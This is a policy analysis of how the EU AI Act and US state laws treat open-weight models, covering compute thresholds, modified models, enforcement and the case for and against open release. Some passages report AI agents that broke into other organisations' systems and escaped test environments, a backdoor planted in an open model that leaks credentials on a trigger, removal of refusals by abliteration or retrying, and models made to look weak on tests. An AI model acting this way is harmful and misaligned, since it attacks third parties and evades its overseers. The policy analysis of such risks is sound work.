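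This procedure gives small open-source developers a way out of their duties that the US state laws don't offer. Under California's law, a developer that crosses 10^26 operations can't escape its duties by showing that its model is mediocre. But the EU procedure requires a good deal of evidence, and a small company has to produce it while complying with the duties it is contesting.

The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider, who can ask for a reassessment after six months if new reasons have arisen. Designation may come too late for some duties to work on an open model, because the provider can't secure copies that people have already downloaded. It can still evaluate the model and report incidents.

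If a developer trains a model using more than 10^25 operations and fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate it a systemic-risk model and fine the developer. The duties then date back to when the model crossed the threshold. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, which should let a company check a model's status before building on it.

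### How many training tokens would Mistral Large 4 need?

Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, uses 49 billion "active" parameters to process each token. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, or 294 billion operations per token for this model. Its training would therefore pass 10^25 operations at about 34 trillion tokens and 10^26 at about 340 trillion.

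The token counts below are hypothetical.

| Training tokens | Operations | Status in the EU | Status in the US state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | Exempt, if the licence qualifies | Not covered |
| 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic-risk | Not covered |
| 100 trillion | 2.9 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic-risk | Not covered |
| 350 trillion | 1.03 × 10^26 | Presumed systemic-risk | Frontier model, with duties that depend on revenue |

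If Mistral trained this model on between 34 trillion and 340 trillion tokens, it would have every systemic-risk duty in the EU, however open the licence. The same model would not make Mistral a frontier developer in California, New York or Illinois, even if the company earned billions. Training on 34 trillion tokens is realistic, since the European Commission cites two much smaller models trained on 36 trillion, but 340 trillion would be exceptional.

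The result depends on using active parameters. The Commission gives the six-operations formula only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token, so the formula uses the total parameter count. Many large models are now "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. For DeepSeek's V3, using all 671 billion parameters would give about 6 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU threshold, while using only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24, well below it. Active parameters are the better choice because the Commission's more general formula counts the operations a model actually performs during training.

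The rule of thumb also leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data. Suppose Mistral trained the model on 30 trillion tokens, which takes 8.8 × 10^24 operations. It selected the best three trillion of those tokens from 15 trillion that it had generated privately with a model of the same size. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the synthetic data took another 1.5 × 10^24. The Commission counts the discarded tokens too, so the total is 1.03 × 10^25. That would put the model over the threshold, although the rule of thumb puts it 12 percent below.

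A developer this close to the threshold can choose an estimate that falls below it. If Mistral reported 8.8 × 10^24 operations, the permitted 30 percent error would allow the true figure to be as high as 1.14 × 10^25. The AI Office could ask how Mistral had calculated its figure, but outsiders would have trouble checking it.

The EU threshold also covers much smaller companies than the American one. A training run of 10^25 operations costs about $6 million to $14 million, a tenth of the cost of a run of 10^26. A start-up with $20 million from investors could pay for one. Even if it released the model as open source and had no revenue, it would have to evaluate the model, report incidents and manage systemic risks.

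The cybersecurity duty makes little sense for a start-up that has released its model openly, because nobody needs to steal parameters that anyone can download. Protection still makes sense before release, while the developer is testing the model and can decide to keep it private.

### Who is responsible for a modified model?

People often adapt open models, but the Act doesn't specify when doing so makes them providers. The Commission says it does only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

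Suppose Mistral trained Large 4 on 40 trillion tokens, and a hospital group adapted it with 2 billion tokens of medical text. The hospital group would not become a provider, because it used only one twenty-thousandth of the original compute. To become one, it would have to train the model on more than 13 trillion tokens, about a third of the original amount. The modified model would then also count as a systemic-risk model, because the original does, and the hospital group would have to notify the Commission.

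For a model without systemic risk, a new provider's duties extend only to its own changes. It must document the modification and summarise the data it added. If the modified model is open source and meets the exemption's conditions, the exemption should waive the documentation duty.

Someone who can't find out or estimate the original model's compute uses a fixed figure instead. The figure is a third of 10^25 operations if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 if it isn't.

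The one-third test can leave a model above the threshold of 10^25 operations without a responsible provider. Suppose Wren releases a second open model, trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, and another company continues the training with 2.5 × 10^24 more, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25. The other company isn't a provider under the test because it added less than a third of the original compute, and Wren's own version is still below the threshold. The Commission calls the test "indicative" and could depart from it, but the company would have a good argument that it had followed the guidelines.

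Removing a model's trained refusal to help with weapons takes very little compute, far less than a third of the amount used in the original training. But it could significantly change the model's systemic risk, which is one of the Commission's criteria.

The guidelines are unclear about distillation. The compute used to train a large model doesn't count towards the total for a smaller model distilled from it. Yet the Commission treats everything a provider develops from its main training run as the same model. Northgate, the imaginary company with $8 billion in revenue, made a phone version of its chatbot by distillation. The US state laws probably don't cover the phone version. In Europe, it could count as a new model below the threshold or as part of the original systemic-risk model.

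Developers can also avoid becoming providers by clearly barring use of their model in the EU. A company that then builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes its provider instead. That company probably couldn't claim the open-source exemption, because a licence that bars use in the EU doesn't let everyone use the model.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can request information, test models itself, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. It prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

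For any company with less than €500 million in turnover, the maximum fine is the fixed €15 million, because 3 percent of its turnover would be less. If Wren sold €2 million of hosting a year and never published its training summary, it could in theory be fined more than seven times its annual sales. The Commission must take the circumstances into account, and it can reduce the fine for a company that follows the voluntary Code of Practice.

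Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train it. Either the user cap in its licence or its training compute would be enough to disqualify it from the exemption.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models about their safety duties, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents model providers. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports that there were more than 30 recipients and that some questions concerned copyright and were aimed particularly at companies that hadn't published training summaries. If that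 is right, the first round of enforcement covers duties that open-source developers still have.

Most of the attention has gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore doubt that the Act covers such an escape. But a Commission official argued that the Act can apply if an escape affects the EU market.

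On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She said formal investigations could follow (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission doesn't appear to have fined any model provider yet.

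None of this has tested the open-source exemption. A dispute could start with a complaint from a company that builds on someone else's model, since the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets such companies report suspected breaches. If Wren claimed an exemption that its licence didn't support, and so withheld information from a customer, the customer could ask the Commission to intervene.

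Checking a developer's compute is harder than reading its licence. Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, asked EU leaders for full enforcement in an open letter, summarised in late November in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results. For an open model trained with close to 10^25 operations, such a check could determine whether the developer has two main duties or the full set.

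The Act requires the Commission to adjust the 10^25 threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology. The official text of 27 July 2026, which includes the Omnibus amendments, keeps the threshold at 10^25, and the Commission's online edition still links to the July 2025 guidelines. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would end the presumption of systemic risk for about 15 of the 18 models that Epoch AI counted in May 2026. Any of those models with a qualifying open-source licence would regain the exemption, unless the Commission designated it or found it had high-impact capabilities.

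## Should open release count for or against a developer?

The EU waives some paperwork for open-source models unless they carry systemic risk, whereas California and New York don't exempt them. The arguments about how to treat open release concern open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download. Releasing a model this way has benefits that support lighter duties, but it can't be undone, which is a reason for stricter ones.

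### Arguments for lighter duties

SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, and a developer that publishes its weights has already disclosed the model itself. Anyone can then test it without asking permission. After the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, downloaded the weights and tested the model's skills and safeguards on its own servers for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had less freedom when they tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, shortly before its weights were due out. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a selection of cyber tests, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

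Published weights don't show how a developer works. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* lists gaps in public knowledge about data acquisition, safety and security practices, testing before release, and what happens after release. Weights may not even reveal what a model will do. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open models, and the altered model disclosed a project's credentials when given the trigger. They thought almost no security tool in use would detect it, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). Outside testing of published weights also comes too late to influence the decision to publish them. Openness may justify excusing a developer from documenting what outsiders can check, but not from testing the model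 before release.

Many open developers are small, which is another argument for counting open release in their favor, but the revenue test already gives small developers lighter duties, and Alibaba, Google, Meta and OpenAI have published weights too. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 by its own figures, so it would fall in the lower tier if it trained a model above 10^26 operations. It was worth about $65 billion in July 2026 and hardly needs its duties reduced again for openness. The lower tier's report also takes an open developer almost no extra work, because SB 53 accepts the seven basic items as part of a model card, the description that developers usually publish alongside the weights.

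The best argument for lighter duties is that openness helps research and competition. Users can adapt an open model, run it without sending data to its developer, and rely on a version that nobody can withdraw, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out. Some safety research is impossible without the weights. Any company with servers can sell access to an open model, and Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that this competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing. The European bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90 percent when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. Hugging Face used open models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because it couldn't get access to closed models that were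 capable enough.

Most of the benefits of open release go to people who pay the developer nothing. A closed company can recover the cost of compliance from its customers, but an open developer may decide that a release isn't worth the trouble. In July 2026 about two dozen companies and groups, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM, signed a letter warning lawmakers against "premature restrictions on open models", according to *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. Nvidia's chief executive posted the letter. Nvidia and Microsoft have a commercial interest in the spread of open models because they sell the chips and cloud services those models run on.

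Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, so if state duties discouraged American releases, some users would turn to Chinese models. CAISI found that one of these, GLM-5.2, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it tested. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the American government should make safer open-weight models a national priority. A bill to promote American open models advanced in Congress in September (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026).

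The state laws, however, require disclosure and don't forbid anyone to publish weights. On the invented budget for Larkspur, the imaginary start-up, disclosure costs about 5 percent as much as one training run. The laws have also applied to almost no open models so far, which means that nearly all the benefits people now get from open models come from models that need no exemption. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b each took between 4 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 operations to train, which is about a twentieth of the state threshold and below even the EU's.

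### Arguments for stricter duties

A developer that finds a weakness in a closed model can fix it for every user at once, ban an account or withdraw the model. It permanently loses these powers when it publishes the weights, because copies can spread to private machines. Holding the model back gives people useful time to repair their systems, even if someone else publishes an equally capable model a few months later. The usual argument for release is that someone else will soon do so, but every open developer can use the same excuse by pointing to the next developer.

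California and New York partly rule out the excuse that the same information is already available elsewhere. Their definitions of catastrophic risk exclude information that people can already find in a similar form, but only if it comes from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not a rival's open model.

Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. CAISI mentions "abliteration", a technique that alters the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. AISI's testers overcame DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals of cyber tasks just by retrying until it complied.

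Closed models aren't safe either. People bypass their safeguards, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's unreleased models. In joint guidance quoted by Help Net Security, Microsoft and Nvidia argue that "weight openness alone does not determine an AI system's risk", since the risk also depends on how people use the model and what protections surround it. That is good advice for a bank choosing a chatbot, but it is less reassuring about a public release because the developer chooses neither the users nor the protections.

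The arguments about monitoring are more evenly balanced. Many people use open models through hosts such as Amazon, Microsoft and Together AI, which can watch for abuse on their own services. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips, so an attacker would probably have to rent hardware to run a model of that size. But a company that rents out chips can normally see how much computing a customer buys, not what the customer asks the model. The hosts also have no duties under the state laws unless they have trained frontier models themselves.

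All of these objections carry more weight as models become more capable. Nobody needs to recall a model that can't do much harm.

### How far do open models trail closed ones?

The added risk of an open release is the harm people could do with it that they couldn't already do with closed models, older open models or an internet search. To measure that directly, researchers would have to compare attackers who have the model with attackers who don't. The main recent studies instead measure how long open models take to match closed ones, which gives a rough idea of how soon an ability becomes available without enforceable safeguards.

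Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the open model with the highest score on its capability index, which combines many benchmarks, and counted the days since the leading model was last not significantly better than that open model. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counted as having caught up if it won at least 5 percent of the comparisons. This standard is generous, and requiring a strictly higher score raises the average lag to six months.

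The true gap may be larger, because open developers seem to tune their models more heavily to public benchmarks and closed laboratories don't always release their best models. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent on a well-known public programming benchmark, close to GPT-5.5's 81 percent, but only 42 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 percent on a private CAISI test of translating software between programming languages. The tasks differ, so this doesn't prove that Z.ai trained for the public test. But *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also found that public benchmarks understate the gap, by almost a factor of two.

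Epoch AI's estimate is useful for judging how quickly general ability spreads. It is weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe, since a model can be good at mathematics and programming without being able to help anyone build a weapon.

AISI's July 2026 study is closer to the harms that the state laws target. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that need an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, in 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model almost seven months older. For most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months. A full-length run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2,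 compared with about $85 with the closed models it matched.

On the same network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it initial access. But in a separate test of 41 browser flaws, it never ran code of its choosing on the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

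These results are good evidence that open models can carry out real steps of an attack and that their safeguards don't prevent it. They aren't evidence that an open model could cause a catastrophe on the scale that SB 53 defines, because the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The lag also can't be used to predict when open models will match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. A lag of four to seven months would mean that open models catch up between August and November, but AISI warns against assuming that they will repeat the jump.

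There is much less evidence on biological weapons. CAISI measured how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The results show that the model's safeguards are weaker than those of American models, but they don't establish whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

### Open models in California, New York and Illinois

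SB 53 has no exemption for open models. It mentions open source only once, in a provision requiring the Department of Technology to consider the open-source community's views when reviewing the definitions. Under the text in AGORA, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which describes an open release almost exactly. A frontier developer must therefore publish a transparency report no later than the day it uploads the weights. The exception for testing and development would be hard to claim if anyone could download the model for any purpose, even if the developer called the upload a research release.

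New York's definition is the same, and its Act exempts only universities in the state and a public research consortium, according to the New York State Senate's text. The Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so it could cover a foreign developer if a stranger runs a copy of its model on a server in Manhattan. New York also counts a "group of persons acting in concert" as a person, so volunteers who trained a frontier model together could be a frontier developer without forming a company.

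Illinois probably treats open models the same way. Its Act also ties transparency reports to deployment, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized".

An open-weight developer can meet most of the heavier duties before release and has trouble with several afterwards. The table uses California's list.

| Duty of a large frontier developer | Can it meet the duty for an open-weight model? |
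|---|---|
| Assess catastrophic risks and publish a summary | Yes, before release |
| Explain how it uses outside assessors | Yes, and outsiders can keep testing afterwards |
| Describe how it protects weights from theft | Yes, because this covers only unreleased weights |
| State any restrictions on use | Yes, but it can't stop people ignoring them |
| Report critical safety incidents | Only the ones it hears about |
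| Describe how it responds to incidents | Yes, but it can only warn users and fix later versions |
| Follow its own safety framework | Yes, unless it has promised to control other people's copies |

The last row matters because breaking a framework can cost a large developer $1 million. A company that promises to ban abusive users everywhere will break that promise as soon as it publishes the weights. A careful lawyer would advise the company to promise less, which would make the framework more accurate but wouldn't make the model safer.

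Incident reporting works worst for open models. The deadlines in California and New York start only once a developer knows of an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred. Neither state requires developers to look for incidents, so a developer that can't see how people use its model may comply without ever learning of one. Open release also narrows what counts as an incident. A developer must report an injury that results from someone stealing its closed model, because the access was unauthorised. Downloading an open model isn't unauthorised access, so the developer has to report the same injury only if it meets one of the other definitions of an incident. Both states also let members of the public report incidents, which helps when a victim or a security company knows which model an attacker used.

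The laws leave another gap for modified copies. Someone who removes a frontier model's safeguards uses far too little computing power to become a frontier developer, and the original developer didn't release the altered version, so nobody has to publish a report on it.

The emergency shutdown powers that officials in California and New York are considering would have the same problem, because an open-weight developer could shut down its own service if the state ordered it to, but not copies of the model that others are running.

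### Open-washing

Open-washing means claiming credit for openness while releasing too little to deserve it. *Rethinking Open Source Generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) scored more than 45 text and image systems on 14 features, including training data, documentation, licence and access. Many systems that their makers called open source were open-weight at best, and many companies withheld information about their training data. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse warned against treating a model as open because of any single feature, such as its licence.

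Researchers at the security company F5 Labs, quoted by Help Net Security, were still complaining in 2026 that the developers of Chinese open-weight models mostly don't disclose their training data and offer no guarantee that nobody tampered with the training.

A legal exemption gives companies another reason to exaggerate how open their models are, and a licence is a poor measure of risk. Suppose a company publishes its weights but bans commercial use. The release does little for competition because honest businesses obey the ban, but it is as risky as a release under the most permissive licence because criminals ignore the ban. Licences are also easy to change. Epoch AI lists DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, as open with restrictions on use, and V3.2, released a year later, as unrestricted. The change made the newer model more useful to businesses but didn't affect what an attacker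 could do with it. The EU can rely mainly on the licence because its exemption waives only paperwork. If the exemption waived risk assessments, a company could avoid them by changing its licence.

An exemption would also have to apply to models rather than developers. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b with open weights on 5 August 2025 and its closed flagship, GPT-5, two days later. If a state exempted "open-source developers" from writing a safety framework, OpenAI could claim the exemption because of gpt-oss-120b, even though GPT-5 is closed.

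Laws would do better to match each waiver to what the developer has published. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025) recommends the Model Openness Framework to developers. The framework treats a model's code, data and documentation as separate components with their own licences, and a law could do the same. A developer that had published only its weights would then have to summarise its training data for the authorities, but one that had published the data would not.

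### Three ways to treat the same open model

Merrow is an imaginary company with $900 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. Before release, outside testers find that the model completes an attack on a simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts. Merrow wants to publish the weights anyway.

The table compares a full exemption for open models, no exemption, and an exemption that lapses. The EU's exemption normally lapses at a compute threshold. Merrow's version lapses if the model completes the simulated attack even once. A developer that claims Merrow's exemption must run the test and publish the result.

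| | Full exemption | No exemption | Exemption that lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must Merrow disclose the test result before or at release? | No | Yes, in summary | Yes |
| Must a safety framework cover the model? | No | Yes | Yes, because the model completed the attack |
| Must Merrow report a disaster it learns about? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What would it owe for a weaker open model, also above 10^26, that never completes the attack? | Nothing | Every duty | The test result, the basic report and incident reports |

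A full exemption for open release would give Merrow the most freedom where its decision is hardest to reverse. It would also create a perverse incentive, because a company could avoid its duties for a dangerous model by publishing it.

Without an exemption, the public learns what the testers found, but only a promise in Merrow's own framework could stop the release. This design is too harsh on the weaker model if outsiders can check it, although the expense is modest for a company with $900 million in revenue.

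The lapsing exemption distinguishes better between the two models, but only if the test is reliable. A developer could try to make its model look weak, and a test on a simulated network doesn't measure whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. Requiring the test from every developer that claims the exemption would at least remove the advantage of not testing. Until tests are more reliable, it is safer for the states to offer no exemption, particularly as small open developers already have the lighter tier.

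Timing is easier to fix. The states let a developer publish its risk summary on the day of release. That may be acceptable for a closed model, which the developer can still restrict the next day, but it is too late for an open one. A state could require the summary four weeks before the weights are released. Moonshot chose to leave a shorter gap when it opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI released their first findings on the model on 23 July. The Manhattan Institute proposes a stricter rule for American laboratories that want antitrust protection to cooperate on security. They would commit to regular open releases, but only of models that had passed an independent risk evaluation.

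A four-week delay would hurt a developer whose model may be the best open model for only a few months. During the delay, Merrow could limit the harm by selling access through its own service, where it could still ban attackers and repair the safeguards.
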